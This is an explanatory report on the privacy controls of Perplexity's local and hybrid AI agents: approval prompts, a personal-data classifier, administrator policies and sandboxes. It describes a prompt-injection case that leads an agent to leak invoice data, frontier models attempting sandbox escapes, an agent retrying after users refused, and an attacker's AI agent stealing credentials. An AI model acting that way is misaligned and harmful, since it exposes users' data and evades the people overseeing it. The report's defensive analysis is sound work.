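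Portable Computer has the same default. People mostly ignore requests that have little to do with what they want, but they allowed about two-thirds of camera requests, presumably because video calls need a camera. They were also three times as likely to share their location if they had just clicked or typed something on the page (27.4% versus 9.0%).

Portable Computer's request is more like the camera request, because it comes up during the user's own task and refusing may mean a worse result. The default will therefore protect someone who has left the desk, but probably not someone waiting for the report.

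Perplexity could still lay out the prompt to favour the safer choice, for example by giving "keep this on my device" the more prominent button. When Google redesigned Chrome's identity warning to steer people away from the suspect site, the share who followed the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

A refusal also has to be final. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the person could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If Portable Computer responded to a refusal by asking again with a slightly shorter extract, users might conclude that refusing was pointless.

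### Showing what the user is agreeing to

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a short approval prompt doesn't reveal the problem.

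The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
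| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in plain words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people in each group, that additional gain could be due to chance. The adjusted difference was a drop of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

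The volunteers were probably also more alert than ordinary users, since half of the requests they saw were bad, and the session was too short to show how people would respond after three weeks. Even so, people with the best prompt approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests.

If Portable Computer shows the exact text, as gmagazine reports, it does fairly well on specific content. In the auditor's case, the text would have revealed the raw invoice rows. But the exact text can take a long time to read. The narrow version of the investor's request is about a page, perhaps 400 words, which takes over a minute and a half at an ordinary speed. The 30-page broad version would take about 50 minutes. The median decision in this study took less than 40 seconds even with the longest prompt, so most people would only skim a page and would hardly look at the rest of a 30-page extract.

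For a long extract, it could help to put a plain statement of the consequence above the text, such as "This would send your client's name, taxpayer number and all 14 holdings to a cloud model." The accountant could read that in a few seconds. None of the launch reports mentions such a summary, though the classifier's flags could supply part of it. The summary would have to be accurate, because a reader who trusted it might not check the text. Hossain and colleagues make the same point about their own design and recommend linking every claim to its evidence. In Portable Computer, clicking on "taxpayer number" could jump to where the number appears in the text.

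Showing the user's original instructions in the prompt would also help, because someone making their fifteenth decision of the day may well have forgotten them. If the accountant began the task by writing "nothing that identifies the client may leave this machine", the prompt could repeat that sentence next to the extract.

Approving each transfer separately also makes it easy to lose track of how much has been sent. The investor might approve a list of fund purchases, a summary of the retirement account, and then a question about a joint owner's income. Each extract is narrow, but together they could disclose much of what the broad version contained. A running list of everything the task had already sent would make this visible, but no launch report describes one, and it might not be enough on its own. When a violation in the experiment depended on several earlier steps, volunteers with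 the full log approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests, and those also told the consequence approved 7 of 30 too.

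## September 2026: Hybrid Compute and automatic detection of personal data

On 1 September 2026, a week after it launched Portable Computer, Perplexity released Hybrid Compute for Macs with Apple processors. Hybrid Compute reverses Portable Computer's order of work by starting a task with a frontier model in the cloud and moving the sensitive steps to a local model on the Mac. Asking before every transfer, as Portable Computer does, would make little sense because most of the work is already in the cloud. Instead, a classifier on the Mac checks outgoing data for personal information, so the protection depends mainly on how much of that information the classifier finds.

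### Planning in the cloud

Suppose the investor has the folder of 1099s on a Mac and asks Hybrid Compute which lots of the expensive fund to sell. A frontier model in the cloud breaks the request into parts. It can look up this year's tax rates itself, but it has a subagent, a second agent that runs on the Mac with a local model, read the forms. The subagent then returns a result to the cloud model, which continues the task.

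Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, told reporters that when a subagent runs part of a task on the Mac, "None of those tokens go to the cloud." That may well be true of the forms themselves, but the cloud model needs some result to plan the next step, such as "the lots bought before 2021 show a gain and the others a loss". In one demonstration, a lawyer's agent worked on privileged case files on a Mac while a cloud agent searched public case law. Nuñez reports that, according to Perplexity, only anonymised legal questions left the Mac. Those questions still came from the files, and a well-informed opponent might learn something from them.

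According to Perplexity's fact sheet, which Sellers reproduces, the classifier checks prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs before anything reaches the cloud. This suggests that the results of local work can leave the Mac, since there would otherwise be no reason to check tool outputs.

The two products compare as follows:

| | Portable Computer | Hybrid Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Where planning happens | On the user's machine | In the cloud |
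| Which steps move | Steps too hard for the local model go to the cloud | Sensitive steps go to the Mac |
| What triggers a prompt | Any request to use a cloud model | Files or text that the classifier flags |
| What leaves if the classifier misses something | Nothing, unless the user approves the unflagged text | The missed text, without a prompt |

A missed detection therefore matters much more in Hybrid Compute. The June plan for the hybrid orchestrator had the same weakness. Once missed text is on Perplexity's servers, its protection depends on the customer's contract and settings. Staff said enterprise contracts can include zero data retention, and pointed individual users to incognito mode and a setting that opts them out of model training.

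In return, the user gets a frontier model's planning throughout the task, but the result still isn't as good as an all-cloud one, because the local model does the private steps. For the investor, those include most of the difficult ones. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* reports that when asked whether Perplexity had compared the two, Staff gave no figures but said a fully cloud-based system's output would "almost always be better".

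### The Privacy Gate's four responses

Perplexity calls the check on the Mac the Privacy Gate. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud* lists four things it can do when the classifier flags something:

- keep the step on the Mac
- mask the sensitive details and send the rest
- refuse the action
- ask the user for consent

Credentials, payment card numbers and government identity numbers get the strictest treatment. This presumably means the gate blocks them from leaving the device or keeps the step local, though Cult of Mac doesn't specify. The taxpayer number on a 1099 would be in this group.

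Only the last response needs a prompt, but several reports describe a prompt as the normal result of a flag. Voorhees writes that the user gets an alert and chooses between the local model and the cloud. Gangwar (2026), in *Perplexity can now split your tasks between the cloud and local AI*, describes a similar choice, in which the user can split the task or "upload everything to the cloud anyway". Engadget reports that the user decides before the work begins, and can review the files that Hybrid Compute proposes to keep local to check that it hasn't missed one.

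These accounts are consistent if the user decides about whole files at the start and the gate handles most of what comes up later by itself. Another demonstration supports this reading, because a private equity associate's agent spent about 40 minutes revising a financial model and a slide deck, using confidential projections, with no human input.

Deciding at the start has an advantage, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single commands. But the user can only review what exists at that point. The subagent writes its results later, and if the classifier detects no personal data in them, they go to the cloud without the user seeing them.

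In a third demonstration, the founder of a pottery shop started a marketing analysis from her iPhone, and Hybrid Compute asked permission to reach the Mac in her studio. Because the Privacy Gate runs on the Mac, it's unclear whether it would have checked a customer's name and address typed into the request before the cloud model received them.

### How masked details come back

Masking lets the cloud model work on a text without receiving the names in it. According to Perplexity's product page, quoted by Hall in *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*, the Mac replaces details such as names and account numbers with stand-ins and puts the real ones back into the cloud model's answer.

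To restore the details, the Mac has to keep a list that pairs each one with its stand-in, but this list never needs to leave the Mac. Suppose the investor, Daniel Whitfield, owns the fund jointly with Maria Gonzalez. The Mac could replace their names with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The cloud model might answer that Person 2 should check her retirement account for recent purchases. The Mac would then look up "Person 2" in its list, put "Maria Gonzalez" back and show the investor the finished sentence.

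The sample code that comes with Perplexity's published classifier replaces every name with the same label, PRIVATE_PERSON. That would make it impossible to tell which owner the answer referred to, so Hybrid Compute must use a different label for each person.

Masking can fail even with a good list. If the classifier detects "Daniel Whitfield" on the first page but misses "Mr Whitfield" on the ninth, the surname reaches the cloud, and the context may show that he is Person 1. If the cloud model rewords a stand-in, for example as "the first owner", the Mac may not recognise it and so won't restore the name.

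Some tasks also need the details that masking removes. The classifier looks for dates, among other things, but applying the rule about buying the same fund within 30 days of a sale requires either the real purchase dates or stand-in dates that keep the same intervals. For a question like the investor's, keeping the step on the Mac may be the only way to protect the details and still give a usable answer.

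### How PII-Tracer labels a text

The classifier, PII-Tracer, has about 0.6 billion parameters. Perplexity has published it as pplx-pii-masking for anyone to download. The version the company recommends for Macs takes up 779 megabytes, so it can run alongside a much larger local model.

PII-Tracer assigns a label to every token rather than writing text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a similar detector, does the same. PII-Tracer reads in both directions, so a word's label can depend on what comes before and after it. This helps with a word like "Chase", which could be a person or a bank.

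The model card for Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* lists nine categories: people's names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, web addresses, dates, account numbers, secrets such as passwords, and other personal information. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, inside, or end of an item, or as a complete item. That makes 36 labels, and one more for tokens that aren't personal makes 37. Gear Live's *Perplexity’s New Mac Feature* (2026) reports that the classifier can spot "37 kinds of personal information", which almost certainly confuses the labels with the categories.

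For each token, the model calculates a score for all 37 labels. Simply taking the highest score each time can produce nonsense, such as a name that begins and never ends. This invented example treats each word as one token and shows only the labels that matter:

| Word | Begins a name | Complete name | Ends a name | Not personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Whitfield | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

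The highest-scoring labels are "begins a name" for Daniel and "not personal" for Whitfield. But "not personal" can't follow "begins a name", because a name that has begun must continue or end. Constrained Viterbi decoding compares only valid sequences and picks the one with the highest total score. "Begins a name" and "ends a name" add up to 8.0, while "complete name" and "not personal" add up to 7.7, so the program masks the surname too.

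A long text has far too many possible sequences to try them all, so the method builds up the answer one token at a time. For every label j at token t, it keeps only the best valid sequence that ends there:

best(t, j) = score(t, j) + the highest best(t − 1, i) among labels i that may come before j

This takes at most 37 × 37 = 1,369 comparisons per token. At the last token, the program picks the label with the highest total and follows the stored choices back to the start. Perplexity's version also has a few adjustable bias terms.

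PII-Tracer can read at most 4,096 tokens at once, so Perplexity's own client program splits longer texts into pieces of that length and repeats the last 512 tokens of each piece at the start of the next. An address cut in half at the end of one piece will then usually appear whole in the next. The 30-page extract from the investor's folder would come to roughly 16,000 tokens and need five pieces.

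A developer who forgets this step gets no error message. In the notes on a version of *pplx-pii-masking* for vLLM, a program that runs models on a server, Perplexity warns that longer inputs are "silently truncated, not rejected". The classifier would check the first seven or eight pages of the investor's extract and report success, leaving the other 22 or so unchecked. Hybrid Compute presumably divides long texts properly, and a tester could easily check this by putting a made-up name on the last page.

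### What the test results count

PII-TRACE is Perplexity's own benchmark for its classifier, PII-Tracer. According to the company, PII-Tracer found 79.4% of recurring identifiers (its recall), compared with 57.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Recurring identifiers are details that appear more than once, such as an account number in both a user's question and a statement.

Testing recurring identifiers makes sense because masking nine mentions of an account number achieves little if the tenth goes to the cloud. The 79.4% could mean that PII-Tracer caught every mention of about four in five identifiers, or about four in five individual mentions, which would be much weaker protection. Journalists covering Hybrid Compute haven't explained which one Perplexity counted or how it built the benchmark.

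Beating GPT-5.6 is impressive for such a small model. But a comparison with other compact detectors would be more useful to someone choosing a privacy tool, because using GPT-5.6 for this job means first sending it the private text.

Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, the Mac version of the classifier, found 74.8% of the characters that belonged to personal details in a benchmark of 13,479 documents, according to its model card. The card doesn't name the benchmark, which may or may not be PII-TRACE. Counting characters gives partial credit, so finding 12 digits of a 16-digit card number would score 75% on that number.

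According to the benchmark, only 41% of the characters it flagged were personal. If Hybrid Compute showed a prompt for each flag, many would be false alarms, which probably teach people to ignore warnings. Results depend heavily on the texts tested. On a public dataset from ai4privacy, the same version scored 95 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed details and false alarms, compared with 53 on Perplexity's benchmark.

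Benchmarks run by a detector's own makers call for particular caution. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), which compares several detectors, excludes such results from its verdicts. One of those detectors, GLiNER Guard, found 87.1% of structured identifiers in its makers' dataset but 70.8% in another. PII-Tracer might or might not show a similar drop on other data.

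Gear Live cites figures from Perplexity in which the classifier's recall falls from about 0.97 on short passages to about 0.69 on documents of more than 10,000 characters. This matters for tax folders, contracts and case files, which are mostly long. Splitting a text into pieces may contribute to the drop, because the classifier can't use page 1 to interpret a surname on page 20. But 10,000 characters is only about 2,500 tokens, which fits into one piece, so there are probably other causes.

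Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce false alarms but could let real secrets through. In one of Perplexity's checks, the classifier found eight kinds of personal details, giving seven a probability of at least 0.92 but the password only 0.43. In another example, it wrongly flagged the letters "SSN" as an account number, also with a probability of about 0.43. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the false alarm but miss the password. The Privacy Gate can apply its rules for credentials, however strict, only to those the classifier flags.

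### The chance of catching everything

A document usually contains several identifiers, so the chance of detecting all of them is lower than the classifier's 79.4% recall. Suppose an extract has five, and the classifier detects each one independently with probability 0.794. The chance that it detects all five is 0.794⁵, or about 32%, so it would miss at least one in about two out of three such extracts. With GPT-5.6's recall of 57.0%, the chance of detecting all five would be about 6%.

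Real errors aren't independent, because whatever makes the classifier miss one detail often makes it miss others. If it has trouble with an unusual surname, it may miss that surname throughout a document. A bad scan of a statement can garble the name, the address and the account number together.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half the extracts are easy, with 97% recall, and half are hard, with 61.8% recall. The average is still 79.4%. The classifier would catch all five identifiers in about 86% of the easy extracts but only 9% of the hard ones, or about 47% overall. Complete protection is then more common than in the simple calculation, but the failures are concentrated in the hard documents, where the classifier often misses more than one identifier. Someone who works mainly with scanned financial records would get much weaker protection than average.

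*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), which presents another small detector, recommends using such detectors as one part of a privacy system because they can still miss identifiers. In Hybrid Compute, another part is the user's initial review of the files, which works best if the user also looks for confidential files that the classifier was not designed to find.

### Confidential text with nothing personal in it

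Confidential information is whatever its owner has a reason or a duty to keep from others, whether or not it identifies anyone. It overlaps with personal information, but the two are far from the same:

| Text | Personal | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| A client's 1099 | Yes | Yes |
| "We will offer $410 million but could go up to $450 million" | No | Yes |
| The chief executive's name in a press release | Yes | No |
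| This year's tax rates | No | No |

A perfect detector of personal information would stop the press release and let the takeover offer through. No list of names and number formats can solve this, because whether a text is confidential depends on the situation. The same sentence about the offer is secret before the deal and may be public a year later.

Many of Perplexity's promotional examples for Hybrid Compute involve confidential material that may contain no personal details, such as management projections, embargoed advertising designs and a shop's revenue figures. Hybrid Compute can still protect this material if it assigns work to the Mac because the files are there, whatever they contain. Nuñez describes such a rule, in which the local subagent handles anything that touches private files or local data. Engadget and Gangwar instead describe a classifier that looks for sensitive content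 and suggests which files to keep on the Mac. That classifier might not flag a spreadsheet of projections with no names in it, and the user would have to notice the omission.

The results of the local work are a problem under either version. Suppose the subagent reads the projections on the Mac and reports to the cloud model that "revenue will fall 12% next year and the company will breach its loan terms in June". The file stays on the Mac, and the sentence contains no name, address or account number. PII-Tracer might flag the date, but nothing else. If it doesn't, the most damaging fact in the file goes to the cloud.

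PII-Tracer also outputs a single score for how sensitive a whole conversation is. Such a score could in principle catch confidential text that contains no personal details, but this one is currently too weak to rely on. Perplexity found that even texts full of personal information scored only about 0.02 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it tells developers to calibrate the score before using it to block anything.

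### Whether Portable Computer uses the same classifier

Portable Computer also checks outbound text for personal information, but the coverage of its launch doesn't name the classifier. PII-Tracer is a plausible candidate. The published model is dated 8 June 2026, well before either product came out. Perplexity tested the vLLM version on a DGX Spark, the main computer featured in Portable Computer's launch, and took the accompanying software from an internal folder for running the classifier on that machine. But Perplexity has not documented a connection, and it could have tested the model on a DGX Spark without using it in Portable Computer.

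If Portable Computer does use PII-Tracer, the investor's 30-page extract is the kind of long document in which it misses the most.

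## October to December 2026: the Mac version and rules set by administrators

On 20 October 2026, seven weeks after Hybrid Compute, Perplexity gave Mac users a local-first mode that, like Portable Computer, works locally first and asks before using the cloud. *Perplexity's Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline* (Hall, 2026) reports that the model and the agent directing the task both run on the Mac, and that files reach the cloud only when the user approves. If the investor asked about the tax folder, a cloud model would plan the work in Hybrid Compute, while in local-first mode the Mac would handle the planning, the reasoning and the reading of the forms.

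### A local agent for the Mac

The agent can also work offline. An investor who turns off the Mac's wifi before opening the tax folder doesn't have to trust a prompt or a classifier, because nothing can leave the Mac while the task runs. But the agent can't look up this year's tax rates while offline, and the app could still send usage data when the Mac reconnects.

When the Mac is online, the agent needs the user's permission to use cloud models. Voorhees lists web browsing and using online apps among the tasks the cloud handles. Portable Computer may work differently. Its connectors seem to run from the user's machine and might post to Slack without separate approval. If Voorhees's short description is exact, a Slack message from the Mac would need approval, but its text would pass through Perplexity's cloud.

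The agent can also work with Notes, Messages, Mail and Numbers if the user permits it. It is unclear whether the user gives this permission once for each app or before each action. The difference matters most for Mail and Messages, which connect to the internet themselves. An email sent through Mail would not pass through Perplexity's cloud, so a rule about cloud approval would not cover it.

The local model is Qwen 3.6 or PPLX Pro, a version of Qwen that Perplexity trained further. Nuñez reports that Hybrid Compute launched with Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. The local-first mode probably uses the same model, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it should answer faster than Portable Computer's 27-billion-parameter model on the same hardware. Perplexity's launch tests used a different model, so those scores are a poor guide to how often the Mac agent will get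 stuck. At four bits per parameter, the 35-billion-parameter model would take up about 17.5 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why Perplexity recommends a Mac with at least 36.

On the Mac, the agent's tools run inside Seatbelt, a sandbox built into macOS. Jon Staff, the Perplexity engineering lead who presented Hybrid Compute, said that when Seatbelt stops a forbidden action, "it'll request permission from the user". The sandbox's limits can therefore lead to more prompts. Staff also said that Perplexity did not allow the agent to run without restrictions, but might one day let certain people run it that way.

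When users open the app, they choose whether to start in the cloud or locally. At the accounting firm with 40 staff, this is another decision for each employee to make. An accountant who picks the cloud gets Hybrid Compute, in which text that the classifier misses can leave the computer without the app asking first.

### Portable Computer on Windows

The Windows version of Portable Computer arrived on schedule in mid-September. Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity’s local AI agent comes to Windows, but only for RTX GPUs* reported on 15 September that it came through Perplexity's existing Windows app and still needed an Nvidia graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. The rule for using the cloud did not change. Geekzone's *Perplexity portable computer is now available on Windows* (2026) describes an agent that identifies when a task needs cloud support and asks before sending information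 off the device.

Two additions affect how well that rule protects people. Users can schedule recurring tasks, so more requests to use the cloud will come when nobody is at the desk. The Windows version also supports local MCP servers, small programs that let the agent operate desktop applications. Such a program may have its own internet connection, which the permission gate doesn't cover because it controls only what goes to Perplexity's cloud.

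### What administrators received

Aman Mahapatra and Justin Greis asked in August for rules that employees could not override. By early December, no public account described a setting that let an administrator turn off Portable Computer's cloud escalation, restrict the models it could escalate to, or keep a log of approvals. Perplexity may describe such a setting in its documentation for business customers, but a firm should ask to see it working before relying on it.

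The closest control is in Hybrid Compute. Nuñez reported on 1 September that administrators could set one sensitivity policy for the whole organisation and audit a full record of what leaves each device. Nobody has reported that either feature extends to Portable Computer or to the Mac's local-first mode.

It is unclear whether a sensitivity policy removes the user's option to send flagged text to the cloud anyway. If it does, it could be a real administrator rule. The policy presumably also depends on the classifier, in which case it would not stop a confidential sales forecast with no names in it from going to the cloud. Because there is only one policy, the accounting firm could not forbid transfers for the family whose contract bans them while allowing them for its 30 other clients.

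With a complete audit record, the firm could show the family's auditor that none of the family's files had been sent to the cloud. But if the record kept the full text of every transfer, the firm would have a second collection of confidential material to guard.

### Enforcing a ban from outside the app

A firm can keep text on its machines without waiting for Perplexity. The bluntest method is a firewall, which checks each network connection against a list of addresses. If the firm blocks Perplexity's cloud, the text stays on the machine even when an accountant approves a request to send it. The block has to be on the machine itself, because an office firewall doesn't cover a laptop at home, and the accountant must not have the administrator password needed to remove it.

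A firewall might also eventually stop the agent from working. Portable Computer needs a paid subscription, and if Perplexity checks subscriptions at the same address that serves its cloud models, the firm cannot block the models without also blocking the check. The Mac's offline mode suggests that Perplexity's software can run without contacting the company for some time, but it does not show how long.

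A list of permitted addresses automatically blocks any server Perplexity adds later, whereas a list of forbidden addresses lets staff connect to it until someone updates the list. However, allowing only listed addresses also leads to more complaints from staff who can't reach harmless websites.

Managed settings are more precise, but the app has to support them. Snowflake, a data company, offers them in its desktop agent, CoCo Desktop. An administrator places a settings file on each computer. The app reads the file at startup and applies it over the employee's choices, so "users can’t loosen the controls it sets", according to Snowflake's *Managed settings*. The file can limit the agent to a list of permitted actions. If the file is malformed or unreadable, the app shows a banner and denies actions by default, so a typing error doesn't remove the firm's protection.

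A setting like this in Portable Computer could turn off escalation and leave everything else running, which is almost exactly what Mahapatra wanted. It would still depend on Perplexity's code applying the file.

Neither method stops an employee from installing an unapproved agent. Microsoft is testing a remedy in Intune, its system for managing company devices. KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* reported in December 2026 that a public preview can mark a Windows computer as noncompliant if it has a restricted app installed, and that another Microsoft service can then block its access to company data. This would help if an accountant installed Portable Computer under a personal account, but it bans the whole app, including local work the firm might allow.

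### OpenShell and one rule worked through

A policy engine outside the agent can be almost as precise as managed settings without depending on the agent's own code. Nvidia's open-source OpenShell, for example, runs an agent inside a sandbox and checks the agent's actions against a policy file written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings.

Digital Applied's *NVIDIA RTX Spark* (2026) describes three layers. The first uses the kernel, the core of the operating system, to isolate the agent's files, processes and network connections. The second, the policy engine, evaluates a request by the program making it and by its destination, method and path. The third, the Privacy Router, decides whether a local or a cloud model should answer a query.

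Suppose the accounting firm wants its agent to read tax guidance on the website of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but never to send anything to a cloud model. In plain words, an invented policy could look like this:

| Program | Destination | Method | Path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's harness | www.irs.gov | GET, which fetches a page | Anything under /publications | Allow |
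| Any | Any other | Any | Any | Deny |

The agent is working on the family's records and can't work out which lots of a fund to sell. The harness tries to send the latest brokerage statement to a cloud model in a POST request to the cloud service's address. The program matches the first line but the destination does not, so only the second line applies. The engine refuses the connection, the harness gets an error, and the statement stays on the machine.

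This rule protects private data mainly by limiting where the agent can send requests. The agent can fetch pages only from the IRS, so an attacker's own site never receives the data. Allowing only GET requests would not be enough, because a page's address can carry private data. Checking the path is harder than checking the destination, because the engine has to decrypt the traffic first.

The same events turn out differently with a prompt and with the rule:

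| Event | With a prompt | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant approves a transfer without reading it | The statement goes to the cloud | The connection fails |
| A leaflet in the folder leads the model to ask for help | The accountant has to notice that the request is unnecessary | The connection fails |
| The agent wants a page of IRS guidance | The accountant may have to answer another request | The page loads without a question |
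| The family agrees to one transfer | The accountant can approve it at once | An administrator has to change the policy first |
| The local model can't do the step | A cloud model may help | The accountant has to do the step or find other help |

The rule would stop all 20 forbidden transfers that the firm's careful staff let through each year in the earlier example. But as the last two rows show, the firm would also lose the cloud model's help even when a sensible person would have accepted it.

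OpenShell could also solve the problem of the other 30 clients. Network rules can't filter text by which client's file it came from, but the firm could create two sandboxes on one machine instead of using a second computer. The first would contain the family's folder and have no route to a cloud model. The second would contain the other clients' folders and have a route to the cloud, with a prompt before each transfer.

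Nvidia wrote in June that OpenShell lets "the user" define what agents can and cannot do. That suits an investor at home, but at the firm, an accountant who can edit the policy file can delete its second line, so the administrator has to own the file.

### The Privacy Router and OpenShell's limits

For clients who allow some transfers, the Privacy Router keeps sensitive material with a local model, sends a query to a frontier model only if the policy permits, and disguises personal information in whatever it sends. It resembles Perplexity's Privacy Gate, except that it follows a policy instead of asking the user each time.

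The disguise will have the same weaknesses as masking in Hybrid Compute. If a contract forbids all transfers, the firm should therefore use the network rule instead of the Router.

Keeping the policy outside the agent also protects against an agent that is too resourceful. Nvidia argues that the abilities that let agents solve problems creatively also help them find paths their instructions don't cover. An agent that can't reach one cloud service might try another, and a rule that denies every unlisted destination would block both.

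Nvidia's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits*, part of a reference design for companies, warns that preventing data theft does not stop an agent from overwriting files, overloading internal systems or making things up. The design puts an OpenShell sandbox inside a virtual machine and resets the sandbox's files between sessions. At the accounting firm, the reset would keep one client's documents from carrying over into the next client's session.

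OpenShell was still a developer preview, at version 0.0.x, when Nvidia presented it for Windows in June, according to Digital Applied, which advised companies to test it before trusting it with regulated work. A firm considering it now should check whether it has reached a stable release.

No public source shows Portable Computer running inside OpenShell. It might not work there if its own sandbox couldn't start inside another one. Nvidia said Hermes would adopt OpenShell on Windows. A firm that chose Hermes would then get the policy engine but lose Perplexity's harness, which did better in Perplexity's own tests.

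### The sandbox that Perplexity published

Perplexity has opened one part of its security software to inspection, the sandbox behind the cloud version of Computer. It introduced the sandbox, called SPACE (Sandboxed Platform for Agentic Code Execution), on 15 July 2026 and made it open source three months later, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Perplexity to give away its AI security software*.

Perplexity built SPACE after trying other companies' sandboxes. *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (Dotson, 2026) reports that some of these sandboxes isolated the agent well but left passwords and keys exposed, while others handled short jobs but not sessions lasting hours or days. SPACE runs each task in a Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine that Amazon developed. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so a program that takes over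 that system still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach other customers' work.

Inside the microVM, only one program, the SPACE Daemon, communicates with the system that manages the sandboxes, according to *Perplexity unveils SPACE, a secure sandbox platform for AI agents*. The daemon carries commands such as start, pause and snapshot. Outsiders can now read the code to check claims like this one and look for mistakes in how SPACE separates tasks or handles credentials. But they can't confirm that Perplexity's servers run exactly the published version.

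Goodtech's *Agents IA en roue libre* reports that frontier models tried to escape from SPACE 118 times and never succeeded. That is a good result, but the article's word "inviolable" overstates it. As with prompt injection tests, a hundred or so trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 2% or 3%.

SPACE is probably not the sandbox in Portable Computer. *What Is Perplexity SPACE?* (Karo, 2026) cites Perplexity as saying that all Computer sessions run on SPACE, but that was in July, before Portable Computer existed. Launch coverage of Portable Computer describes a sandbox enforced by the user's operating system and doesn't mention a microVM. Firecracker also needs a Linux host, so the Windows version could not use it directly. The Mac app uses Seatbelt. The Linux version could in principle use SPACE, but Perplexity has not documented that it does. The investor can therefore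 learn little from the release about the sandbox on their own machine, and nothing about the permission gate.

### The attack on Perplexity's cloud

Once a user approves a transfer, the safety of the text depends on the cloud that receives it. On 2 December 2026, Perplexity disclosed that an attacker's autonomous AI agent had spent two weeks trying to steal credentials from its cloud systems. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, reports that the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes at its peak on 2 November, and also tried to reach other customers' data. Perplexity says that its controls blocked every probe. This is the company's own account, but its detail about the methods and failed lookups makes it more credible than a bare denial. The agent did breach two other companies. At one, it found a working access token in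 a code repository's deleted history and used it to take control of a customer's workspace. That customer had no approval prompt that could have stopped the attack, and an investor whose brokerage statement was already on a server would have none either.
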